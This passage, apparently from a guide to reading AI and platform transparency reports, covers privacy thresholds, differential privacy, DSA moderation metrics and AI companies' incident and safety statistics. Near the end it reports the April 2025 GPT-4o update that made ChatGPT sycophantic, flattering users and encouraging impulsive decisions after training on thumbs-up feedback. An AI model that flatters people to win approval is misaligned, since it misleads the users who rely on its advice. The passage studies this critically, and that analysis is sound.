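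A threshold should count people rather than uses, because one person can account for 50 uses. It also shouldn't be a percentage, for the reason that applies to the 2% rule in New York's Local Law 144. The right minimum also depends on the subject. Narrowing a group down to 20 real people who want advice on ending a relationship is much more serious than narrowing it down to 20 who like swimming, a comparison taken from Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026).

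### What differential privacy adds and costs

Differential privacy adds random noise to published figures, enough that including or leaving out any one person changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of *e*^*ε*. A smaller *ε* (epsilon) gives more privacy but requires more noise. For a count in which each person appears once, the standard method adds noise that stays within ±3/*ε* about 95% of the time.

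| True count | Published count when *ε* = 1 | Published count when *ε* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 to 7 | −26 to 34 |
| 560 | 557 to 563 | 530 to 590 |

Subtracting published figures no longer reveals an exact count, because the result contains the noise from each of them. Unlike a suppression threshold, the noise also provides a guarantee that holds whatever else a reader knows, including facts the publisher never thought of.

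The noise mainly distorts figures for small groups. Noise of ±3 hardly affects a count of 560 failures, but with 4 failures in 50 uses, it could put the reported failure rate anywhere from 2% to 14%, before allowing for sampling error. If one person can contribute five uses, the noise has to be five times as large. Repeated releases also weaken privacy, because their *ε* values add up. A publisher who wants a total *ε* of 1 over twelve monthly reports has only 1/12 for each, which means noise of about ±36. Differential privacy therefore suits large totals and infrequent reports better than monthly figures for small clinics.

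### The minimums Anthropic applies

Anthropic uses a system called Clio, now renamed Anthropic Insights, to study how people use its chatbot, Claude. The system has Claude summarise each conversation, leaving out identifying details, then groups similar summaries into clusters and writes a description of each cluster. It then drops clusters that are too small and has a model check the remaining descriptions for private information. In Anthropic's tests, described in *Clio* (2024), about 10% of raw conversations contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

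Published accounts give different minimum cluster sizes. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from Clio, gives 50 conversations as an example. Willison, a software developer and blogger, reported a goal of at least 1,000 users per cluster. Anthropic's August 2026 description mentions a minimum number of conversations or accounts but does not specify it.

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on the kinds of work people bring to Claude, is more specific. For the first report, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) sorted a million conversations into nearly 20,000 job tasks. They excluded any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts, both to protect privacy and to reduce noise.

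The threshold for counting a task as used affects the results. The researchers found that about 36% of occupations used Claude for at least a quarter of their tasks, but a task with 14 conversations counted as unused. With the same threshold and a sample of ten million conversations, more tasks would qualify and the 36% would probably rise, even if nobody changed how they used Claude. Such figures are comparable over time only if the sample size and threshold stay the same or someone adjusts for the change.

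Anthropic's *Data Documentation* for the index's fourth report, which covers a week in November 2025, gives minimums of 200 conversations for a country and 100 for a region within one. These minimums are low for any further breakdown. If 20 of a country's 200 conversations concern coursework, the 95% interval for that share runs from 6.6% to 14.9%. Anthropic puts the conversations it filters out for privacy into a "not classified" category, along with those the system could not classify. Mixing the two makes it harder to recover a hidden count by subtraction, but readers also can't tell how much the privacy rules removed.

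Anthropic sometimes merges small groups instead of dropping them. In a survey for the index's June 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) combined occupations that had few respondents with others that had similar exposure to AI. It also left out respondents with fewer than five Claude sessions, to reduce noise.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups studied Claude conversations through the system, receiving only clusters and counts. Before sharing the results, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users. The specialists identified nobody but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially.

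Anthropic accepts that readers can sometimes recover a suppressed count. If a cluster of 100 conversations is 70% "low" frustration and 29% "medium", the one remaining conversation must be "high". The company treats this as a privacy harm only if it reveals something about an identifiable person, small group or organisation. That standard is reasonable for one anonymous conversation among millions, but it would not protect the four Korean-speaking patients at the clinic.

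An attacker could also fill a cluster with fake conversations, and a minimum of 50 conversations offers little protection if 49 of them are fake. Anthropic considers this possible but impractical, because it announces the sampling period only afterwards and draws a random sample from a very large volume of traffic. A hospital that reports on every conversation, on a known schedule, would not have these defences.

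Minimum group sizes also remove rare events, however serious. *Clio* describes the system as not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore drops the minimums and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results to individual accounts. A public report that applies minimums may omit failures that the company's own staff can see.

### Options for a cell that is too small

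Merging groups is the simplest option, but it works only if the tool is likely to fail for the same reason in each group. In the three-hospital example, merging Spanish speakers across the sites, or both languages at hospital C, would hide how badly the tool fails in Spanish at C. An "other" category is usually the worst choice, since the groups in it may have nothing in common except being small.

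A longer reporting period keeps the group intact. But a group with 50 uses a month would take almost two years to reach 1,140, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. A rolling 12-month figure is a fair compromise for a stable system, as long as the report marks when the model changed.

Oversampling helps when a group has many uses but evaluators have graded few of them. Evaluators could grade 300 uses from each of the six combinations of hospital and language, 1,800 in all, instead of grading a random sample. If the system failed in 60 of the 300 uses from Spanish speakers at C, the interval would run from 16% to 25%. A random sample would need about 15,000 uses to include 300 from that group. When evaluators calculate the pooled rate, they must weight each group by its real share of uses. A simple average of the six rates would be 5%, more than twice the correct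 2.36%.

When a group is too small for a precise failure rate, a range is better than a blank. A manager who reads "between 3% and 19%, from 50 uses" can see that the system might be failing badly and that more data would help. When an exact count would threaten privacy, the publisher can give a band such as "1 to 9 people", after checking that readers cannot narrow it by subtracting other published figures from a total. A report should also use different symbols for zero failures, too few cases and figures withheld for privacy, because readers often take any empty cell to mean that nothing went wrong.

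For the smallest groups, reading each case is often most useful. Four failures can't establish a rate, but if all four come from the same faulty Spanish template, the hospital knows what to fix. The reviewers can work confidentially and publish the fault and the repair without the count.

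## Reading platforms' transparency reports

The largest social media platforms usually have enough cases to measure. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, counted 630 million moderation decisions that eight platforms had filed with the European Union for the second half of 2025. With so many decisions, chance has very little effect on the published figures, but readers still have to work out what each figure counts.

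### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to publish transparency reports every six months, with accuracy figures for each of the EU's 24 official languages. It also requires platforms to send the European Commission a record of each decision to remove or restrict content, with the reason for it. The Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* describes the public database that has held these records since September 2023.

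Each platform used to choose its own format. Since July 1, 2025, platforms have had to collect data for the European Commission's common template, and the first reports to use it came out in February 2026. The template calls for accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content". Taken literally, this would mean that recall is always 100% and accuracy equals precision, because a set that contains only removed items contains no missed violations. No platform's figures fit that pattern, so all of them must have used some wider set. Each platform chooses this set itself and has to describe its method in a text field.

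An item counts towards the language of the part that breaks the rules. A German video with illegal English subtitles counts as English, and a violation that is only in the images counts towards no language. An overall accuracy figure can therefore include items that don't appear in any language row.

### Who reported by language

| Platform | Breakdown of accuracy in the first common-template report |
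|---|---|
| Facebook, Instagram | All 24 languages |
| LinkedIn | 22 languages |
| X | 7 languages |
| Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube | By country |
| Pinterest | None |

Trujillo and colleagues are inconsistent about LinkedIn. In their main analysis they count 22 languages for it, but in their notes on individual platforms they criticize it for reporting by country. The first is more likely to be correct, because they also cite LinkedIn's explanation that its interface supports only 15 EU languages. Checking LinkedIn's data file would show which is right.

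Snapchat explained that it generally does not track the language of content, and for some types cannot, so it used country as a stand-in. A figure for Belgium would mix Dutch, French and German. The researchers suggest that Pinterest may have left out the language breakdown because its content is mostly visual.

Reporting accuracy for every language also requires people who can judge the decisions in each one. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a study by the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, reports that Facebook and Instagram share moderators who cover 23 of the 24 languages, including 2,961 Spanish speakers and one Maltese speaker. Yet both platforms reported accuracy in all 24. A regulator should ask who checked the decisions in the language that no moderator speaks, and how many were checked in Maltese.

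### High accuracy with low recall

Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00 and a recall of 0.52. For content that users post, YouTube reported an accuracy of 0.99 and a recall of 0.0015. Accuracy can be this high when recall is low because most posts break no rules. Meta says in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that it removed less than 1% of the content on Facebook and Instagram.

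Suppose that 4,000 of a million posts break the rules. The table applies each platform's precision and recall to them.

| | Violations caught | Violations missed | Harmless posts removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No moderation at all | 0 | 4,000 | 0 | 99.6% |
| YouTube's rates | 6 | 3,994 | 1 | 99.6% |
| Facebook's rates | 2,080 | 1,920 | 87 | 99.8% |

All three accuracies round to 1.00 because the 996,000 harmless posts make up most of the posts counted, and a system gets nearly all of them right by leaving them alone.

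YouTube's reported recall is so low that the company may be defining recall in an unusual way. If human reviewers make the final decision on most of what the software flags, and YouTube counts only fully automatic removals as caught, recall could be close to zero even when the software finds many violations. For advertisements, YouTube reported a recall of 0.9996.

A reader can check what kind of items a platform tested. Every error is either a missed violation or a wrongful removal, so if all three measures come from the same items,

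share of items that break the rules = (1 − accuracy) / ((1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision)

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Calculated share that break the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | at most about 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | at most about 2% |
| YouTube | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | 1.1% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 3% to 11% |
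| YouTube (ads) | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.9996 | 59% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 63% to 86% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | no possible value |

The ranges allow for rounding in the published figures. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube seem to have tested their systems on roughly ordinary content. Nearly all of TikTok's items broke the rules, so they may have been posts that its software or users had already flagged. If so, TikTok's recall of 0.94 leaves out violations that nobody noticed, and it isn't evidence that TikTok catches a larger share of violations than Facebook does.

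Snapchat's reported accuracy, precision and recall cannot all describe the same set of items. At that precision and recall, accuracy would be at least about 0.89 whatever the mix of items, and Snap reports a lower figure. Snap must have calculated the measures on different items or combined separate results with different weights. Snap also replaced the February version of its *European Union DSA Transparency Report* (2026) on April 1, so anyone quoting the report should state which version they used.

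### How a platform could measure recall

Precision is fairly easy to estimate, because reviewers can check a random sample of removals. Recall also requires an estimate of the violations still on the platform. Davy argues in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that platforms are well placed to make this estimate. Unlike criminologists, who have to survey victims to find unreported crimes, a platform can see everything its users post and have people judge a sample. Davy, a former data scientist on Canva's trust and safety team, adds that companies already use such measures internally.

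Estimating how many violations were missed takes many reviews when violations are rare. With Facebook's rates in the constructed example, reviewers who checked 10,000 of the posts left up would find about 19 violations. The 95% interval for the number missed would run from about 1,200 to 3,000, which would put recall anywhere from 41% to 63%. Repeating this in 24 languages would take 240,000 reviews every six months, and the reviewers would still disagree about borderline posts.

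A platform can save effort by oversampling posts that its software scored as suspicious but did not remove. Suppose the most suspicious 50,000 of the remaining posts contain 1,500 of the 1,920 missed violations. A check of 5,000 of them would find about 150, enough for a good estimate. But if reviewers then checked 5,000 of the other 948,000 posts and found no violations, there could still be up to about 570 in that group, by the rule of three. These would be the violations the software is worst at recognising, such as posts that use slang in a language it handles badly.

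Reviewers can also sample views instead of posts. A missed post with a million views then counts as much as a million missed posts with one view each, which better reflects the harm done. The template requires such a measure, for example the percentage of views that go to violating content. Recall per post can rise while exposure gets worse if the few missed posts are widely viewed.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the company would start using AI to help measure how common violating content is. That could make large samples affordable, including in small languages. But if the measuring system misses the same content as the moderation system, the estimate of recall will be too high, so people would still have to grade a sample in each language.

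### A denominator without the misses

Meta's enforcement reports long featured a "proactive rate", the share of content Meta acted on that it had found before any user reported it. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* contains a similar figure. YouTube originally reported that it removed 843 million comments in July to September 2023 and that automated systems flagged 99.5% of them. Google later revised the data because of software bugs.

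The proactive rate's denominator includes only removed content. Suppose 10,000 posts break the rules, software finds 1,900, users report another 100, and nobody notices the other 8,000. The proactive rate is 95%, although the software caught only 19% of violations. If users then stop reporting posts, the rate rises to 100% while 100 more harmful posts stay up. The rate still shows how much enforcement depends on users.

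### What appeals can show

Before the template, Meta's indicator of accuracy was an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that it later reversed. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers January to June 2025, gives 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. It also gives rates for content on Facebook in each official language:

| Language | Overturn rate |
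|---|---|
| Slovenian | 5.9% |
| Romanian | 6.0% |
| English | 10.7% |
| German | 18.5% |
| Spanish | 20.6% |
| Italian | 23.1% |
| Maltese | 24.7% |

All 24 language rates are above the pooled rate of 4.1%, so the pooled rate must include decisions that the language rates leave out, probably mostly account closures. Facebook's software closed 105 million accounts in the period and removed 19 million pieces of ordinary (unpaid) content, and fewer than 1% of all closed accounts were restored after an appeal. The pooled rate therefore mostly reflects how well Meta recognises fake accounts, and is of little use to someone whose Italian post was removed.

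Meta calls the rate only "directionally" approximate, because some restored posts did break the rules and some mistakes never get corrected. Facebook's precision in the next report was 0.96, almost exactly 100% minus 4.1%. If Meta calculated precision that way, it counted each wrongful removal it never reversed as correct, and true precision may be lower.

Overturn rates also depend on who appeals. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts in each of two languages, 1,000 of them by mistake, and reverses every mistake that a user appeals. If half the affected users appeal in one language and a tenth in the other, the overturn rates are 5% and 1%. Moderation looks five times better in the second language only because fewer of its users appeal. Meta's 24.7% overturn rate for Maltese could reflect poor moderation, users who appeal unusually often, or both.

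The choice of denominator matters as well. These figures are for content that Facebook removed in the EU in the same six months:

| Policy | Removals | Share appealed | Restored, as a share of appeals | Restored, as a share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 21% | 12% | 2.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 1,577,212 | 2.6% | 94% | 2.5% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 14% | 55% | 7.6% |
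| All ordinary content | 23,800,120 | 9.5% | 35% | 3.3% |

Facebook restored the same share of the content it removed for hateful conduct as for cybersecurity violations. But cybersecurity appeals were eight times as likely to succeed, because few people appealed those removals and those who did usually had good grounds. These figures are approximate because some appeals concern removals from an earlier period.

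Davy gives an example of how appeals data can be useful even though they don't measure accuracy. In late 2024, Meta roughly doubled its enforcement against nudity and sexual content. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number that succeeded more than doubled. This suggests Meta was removing more harmless posts, but it doesn't show how many. Appeals can also reveal missed violations. In the first half of 2025, people made 1.94 million complaints about Facebook leaving up content they had reported, and about 10% of those complaints led to a removal.

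How platforms compare on complaints also depends on what the complaints are divided by. The Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati found that TikTok received about 14,100 complaints a month per million users and Instagram about 4,900. But per 100 decisions the platforms made on their own initiative, TikTok received about five complaints and Instagram about 15. Rates per user also require an accurate user count. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents, so its rates per person are too low there.

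Users who lose an appeal to the platform can turn to an outside body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, had received nearly 10,000 disputes by its first report, according to Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. More than 3,300 were within its remit, and it had decided over 1,500. Each case came from a user who knew the centre existed and cared enough to complain. A high overturn rate would therefore show that the platforms' own appeals leave clear mistakes uncorrected, but not that platforms get most decisions wrong. To estimate the overall error rate, the centre would need a random sample of decisions, including ones that nobody contested.

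The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) presents almost 50 million reversals by platforms as a success. These reversals show that the right to challenge a decision has practical value. But the count doesn't measure accuracy, because it has no denominator and would grow if platforms made more mistakes.

### Checking reports against the database

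The template and the database now use the same categories. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) presents this as a way to find mismatches between them. Trujillo and colleagues compared the actions platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms. These actions should be the same in both places.

| Platform | Actions in the report (millions) | Actions in the database (millions) |
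|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.81 | 183.87 |
| Instagram | 55.92 | 53.09 |
| Pinterest | 184.34 | 168.57 |
| TikTok | 258.69 | 169.18 |
| YouTube (ads) | 48.25 | 48.98 |
| YouTube (other content) | 29.95 | 0.17 |
| Snapchat | 19.79 | 0.69 |
| LinkedIn | 4.01 | 0.15 |
| X | 20.87 | none |

Across all eight platforms, the reports contain about 27% more actions than the database, a difference that could be mistaken for careless record-keeping. But the gap varies widely by platform. Facebook's counts nearly agree, while LinkedIn's differ by a factor of 27 and YouTube's, excluding ads, by nearly 180. Including ads would reduce YouTube's gap to a factor of 1.6.

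For actions that follow a notice of illegal content, some platforms instead have higher counts in the database than in their own reports. Snapchat has 1.76 million in the database and 2,961 in its report. It may be treating ordinary user reports as legal notices in one place but not the other. The Danish study supports this explanation. It found that Snapchat's count of notices about the sexual exploitation of minors fell from 50,000 a month to about 100 after Snapchat changed its reporting method for the new template. A reader who saw only those two counts might conclude that the problem had almost disappeared.

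Unlike a summary, a record for each decision lets researchers combine categories however they like, follow changes by the day and see when records stop arriving. X filed almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period, and its typical record then arrived 31 days after the decision. TikTok filed nothing on 36 days.

But the records don't include the post or identify the user, so nobody can use them to judge whether a decision was right. They also cover only posts that a platform acted on. Nobody could therefore calculate precision or recall from them, even if the database were perfect.

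Some of the fields are unreliable too. X reported that it made nearly all its decisions without automation and on the same day the content was posted, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. Facebook and Instagram marked no decisions as fully automated, although their reports describe extensive automation. Platforms also put about 240 million decisions under the vague category "other", including 91% of Snapchat's decisions and 70% of Facebook's.

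Under the DSA, approved researchers can also apply for access to a large platform's internal data. They could request a random sample of posts in one language, including posts the platform left up, and use it to estimate the missing error rates themselves.

Trujillo and colleagues' results cover only the first round of common-template reports. LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, X and YouTube published their second-round reports in August 2026, according to the Commission's list. A reader should recalculate the share of tested items that break the rules before treating a change between rounds as progress. For example, if Facebook's recall rose from 0.52 to 0.90 while that share rose from 1% to 60%, Facebook would have changed its test, and its moderation might be no better.

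## Reading AI companies' reports on their own systems

AI companies have more freedom than the large platforms over how they report. Some now have legal duties to disclose risks and incidents, but they mostly decide for themselves which figures to give and how finely to split them. Most of what they publish falls into five types:

| Publication | Usual unit | What it can show | What it leaves out |
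|---|---|---|---|
| System card | One model, before release | Test results, sometimes by language | Faults that arise in the product later |
| Usage study | Country, task or kind of user | What people use the system for | Whether the answers were any good |
| Threat report | One case of misuse | How the misuse worked | How common it is |
| Incident account | One fault | Cause, dates and repair | Faults that nobody noticed |
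| Statistics on sensitive conversations | Users or messages in a week | Rough size of a problem | What happened to the people |

A system card describes a model, but people use a product built around it. The card stays the same when the company changes the product's settings or the servers behind it. Cards also omit information about the models themselves. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers of the leading models rarely report results on benchmarks for responsible AI, a field that includes fairness and privacy.

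Usage studies often have finer breakdowns. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations by task, subject to minimum group sizes, and OpenAI splits ChatGPT use by country, age and gender. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports that practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1%. Despite writing's smaller share, the number of writing requests rose if total requests grew by more than 62% over the period.

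OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) covers only individual plans, so someone who switches to an employer's account drops out of the data. If programmers switch more often than other people, coding's share of reported use will fall even if they write as much code with ChatGPT as before.

Threat reports describe cases of misuse without showing how common misuse is. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) describes one that Anthropic published in September 2026. Its cases include a surveillance system in Mali that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. Such detail can help governments and other developers recognise a similar operation. But the report includes only cases that Anthropic detected and disrupted. If the next report contains twice as many, misuse may have doubled or Anthropic may have become better at finding it.

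### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three separate faults in the systems that run its models, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) recounts:

| Fault | Models affected | When |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | Worst hour on August 31, with 16% of requests affected |
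| Misconfigured servers corrupted the output | Opus 4 and 4.1 | August 25 to 28 |
| | Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 |
| A software error disrupted the choice of the next word | Haiku 3.5 | Almost two weeks |

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, and the faults had different symptoms on different platforms. A pooled quality score would have diluted all of these symptoms, while separate figures for each model, chip and day would have made the faults much easier to find.

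The 16% applies only to one model in its worst hour. If traffic were even and 1% of requests had gone wrong in each of the other 23 hours, the figure for the day would be about 1.6%, and a company could truthfully publish either number.

### Why requests and users give different figures

In the three-hospital example, the same failures could fall on a few patients or on many. The gap between those possibilities widens as each person sends more requests. Suppose 16% of requests go wrong in an hour and every user sends the same number of them:

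| Requests per user | Users affected if faults strike at random | Users affected if the same people are hit every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 41% | 16% |
| 10 | 83% | 16% |

In the last row, the random fault gives most users one or two bad answers out of ten. The persistent fault leaves 84% of users unaffected and gives the other 16% only bad answers. The affected share could be below 16% if those users send more requests than others.

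The company needs the share of requests to estimate how many answers went wrong, and the share of users to know how many people to notify. Ideally it would also publish the distribution of bad answers per user, such as how many users got one, two to five, and more than five.

For programming, the task may be a better denominator than either. If a task takes 50 requests and 1% of requests go wrong at random, about 40% of tasks contain at least one fault. Not all of those tasks fail, because a model can correct its mistakes.

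Anthropic's evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes", according to the company's explanation quoted by Willison (2025) in *Anthropic*. A test that scores only the final result will pass a model that made two mistakes along the way and recovered from them, even though the user had to wait longer and may have trusted it less.

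Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis, because they limit when Anthropic's engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users have not sent in as feedback. The engineers therefore had least access to the conversations of people who noticed nothing or left without complaining. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and tools for investigating feedback without weakening privacy. Mike Hearn, a critic quoted by InfoQ, thought the company should rely less on evaluations and more on conventional software tests, which check whether code gives exactly the right output and so can catch an error that barely changes an average.

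### Claude Code in spring 2026

A similar episode followed in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes:

| Change | Dates | Who was exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 to April 7 | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Users of the same models who returned to a session after more than an hour |
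| An instruction to write shorter replies | April 16 to 20 | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

Developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API were not affected. Some Claude Code users had two of the problems at once, while others had none. Anthropic says the combined effect looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation" and was hard at first to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

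The second fault shows how easily this can happen. Suppose 10% of sessions sit idle for more than an hour, and the bug cuts the success rate in those sessions from 80% to 60%. The overall rate falls from 80% to 78%. Splitting the results by idle time would reveal the full 20-point drop, but few evaluators would think to do that before they knew about the bug.

Internal use did not help much in finding the bug, because many staff used a different version of the tool from the public one. An unrelated display change also hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic's staff were a convenient sample that differed from its customers, as were the coworkers whose data some teams in Madaio and colleagues' study considered using for testing.

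The third change passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, and one of them showed a 3% drop. Detecting a drop that small takes many tasks. If a model solves 80% of tasks, an evaluator needs about 2,900 tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 77%. The evaluator needs fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks.

Complaints do not reliably show when a fault occurred. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported complaints on April 14, after Anthropic had fixed the first two faults and before it introduced the third. Complaints still mattered more than the tests in this case. Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made it possible to find the faults.

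The account is unusually clear about causes and dates, but it doesn't give the share of requests or users that any of the three changes affected. Customers can use it to work out whether their own sessions were exposed, but without those shares, regulators can't use it to judge whether this episode was worse than the one in 2025.

Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the public version and to release risky changes gradually. If the company chooses at random who gets a change first, it can also measure the change's effect by comparing those people with everyone else over the same days and with the same mix of tasks.

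### How many people OpenAI's percentages represent

OpenAI's October 2025 figures on sensitive conversations look tiny as percentages, but ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to a statement by OpenAI's chief executive cited in Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*.

| | Possible psychosis or mania | Suicidal planning or intent | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
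| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| People per week | 560,000 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |

The columns overlap, because one person can show signs of more than one problem. The total is therefore somewhere between 1.2 million people and just under 3 million. The message figures are also imprecise, because 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015% before rounding.

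Converting a weekly figure into a yearly one requires knowing how many people are counted in more than one week. If 560,000 people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the yearly total could range from 560,000, if they were always the same people, to 29 million, if they were different people each week. A steady percentage can also hide growth in the number of people affected. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, so a constant 0.15% would have meant 750,000 people then and 1.2 million by October.

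OpenAI warns that these events are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the results considerably. If the estimates simply count the users whom its software flags,

true number = flagged number × precision / recall

The 560,000 would represent 350,000 people if precision were 50% and recall 80%, and 896,000 if those values were reversed. OpenAI explains the trade-off between precision and recall but does not publish either value, so readers cannot correct the figure.

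### Whether the answers improved

OpenAI published the figures to announce that an update to its GPT-5 model had improved ChatGPT's answers. It measured the improvement in three ways. The table shows the fall in undesired responses. For the automated test, this fall is calculated from the model's scores before and after the update.

| | Severe mental health symptoms | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
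|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Automated test | 89% | 61% | 94% |
| Ratings by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The automated test shows the smallest improvement for suicide and self-harm, while the clinicians saw the largest improvement there. The two results are not directly comparable, because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o and the automated test compared it with an earlier GPT-5. The clinicians also agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. A reader should at least avoid quoting any one of these numbers as the improvement.

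OpenAI does not give the starting rate for the 65% fall in real conversations. A fall from 10% to 3.5% and a fall from 1% to 0.35% are both 65%. If each of the 560,000 people received one relevant answer a week, about 20,000 would still get a bad one each week in the first case and about 2,000 in the second. The automated tests can't show the starting rate either. The new model fell short in 8% of the mental health test, but OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to cause failures.

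### The breakdowns that were missing

OpenAI did not split the October 2025 prevalence figures by age, language, country or length of conversation, though each split could change what a reader would do.

Suppose teenagers are 5% of users, and 0.5% of them show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. If the rate for everyone else were 0.13%, the overall rate would still be 0.15%. That figure would hide a group of 40 million people whose rate is nearly four times that of other users, including 200,000 who show these signs that week.

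If the detection software catches 80% of cases in English and 40% in another language, speakers of the second language will seem half as likely to be in distress. They may also be less likely to get a safe answer if the same software decides when to switch them to a safer model.

Advice to call a crisis line is useful only in countries where the line operates. If a report gives only an overall rate of good answers, the answers counted as good could include many that send people to a number they can't reach.

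Researchers at Mpathic found that leading chatbots mostly avoid dangerous answers to prompts about suicide but still struggle when risks emerge over a long conversation, according to Axios' *Chatbots still pose mental health risks* (2026). OpenAI reports more than 95% reliability on a set of difficult long conversations. At 95%, one in 20 conversations goes wrong if the figure is per conversation. If it is per reply and failures are independent, 79% of conversations with 30 replies contain at least one failure.

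The age split has since become easier to produce. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the company automatically gives a separate version of ChatGPT to people who say they are 13 to 17 or whom its software estimates to be under 18. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) also reports a figure for teenagers alone: nearly nine in ten use ChatGPT for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a single week. Parents can't learn much about risk from that figure, because it includes teenagers who ask for help with homework on Monday and about self-harm on Thursday.

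OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers the report alongside findings that alerts had not reached parents. In the same month, the advocacy group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens, found failures in five areas and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Outside tests like this can prove that a safeguard fails, but only OpenAI has the data to estimate how often it fails for real teenagers.

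*What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists the figures Common Sense Media wanted when the teen version came out, including how many families have linked their accounts, how long alerts take and how often the system fails to send one. These figures have to be read together. If 30% of teenagers have a linked parent and the system sends 80% of the alerts it should, a parent hears about only 24% of cases.

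### When users like the fault

A finer breakdown does not help if the measure is wrong. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28, three days after completing the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model did well on most of the company's standard tests and that the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because users had responded well.

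A constructed example shows why splitting those ratings by topic might have made matters worse:

| | Thumbs-up before | Thumbs-up after | Sound advice before | Sound advice after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 80% | 82% | 90% | 90% |
| Personal decisions | 80% | 88% | 85% | 60% |

The update raises user ratings most in conversations about personal decisions, which is also where it does the most harm. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and someone who receives bad advice may not realize it was bad for months. An evaluator would need a second measure, such as a review by people with no stake in the conversation.

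The ratings were also not an independent check. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses as a training signal, then used the same kind of feedback to judge the result, so a model that had learned to win approval would score well.

OpenAI had tested several changes separately, and each looked beneficial. It now thinks that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each change alone could not have revealed this combined effect, just as separate results by hospital and by language could not reveal the fault affecting Spanish speakers at hospital C.

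The account gives no ratings and no estimate of how many people acted on bad advice, but it is useful for showing how OpenAI reached the wrong decision. The company has since said it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user tests look good, and give more weight to expert testers' impressions.

### How much companies disclose

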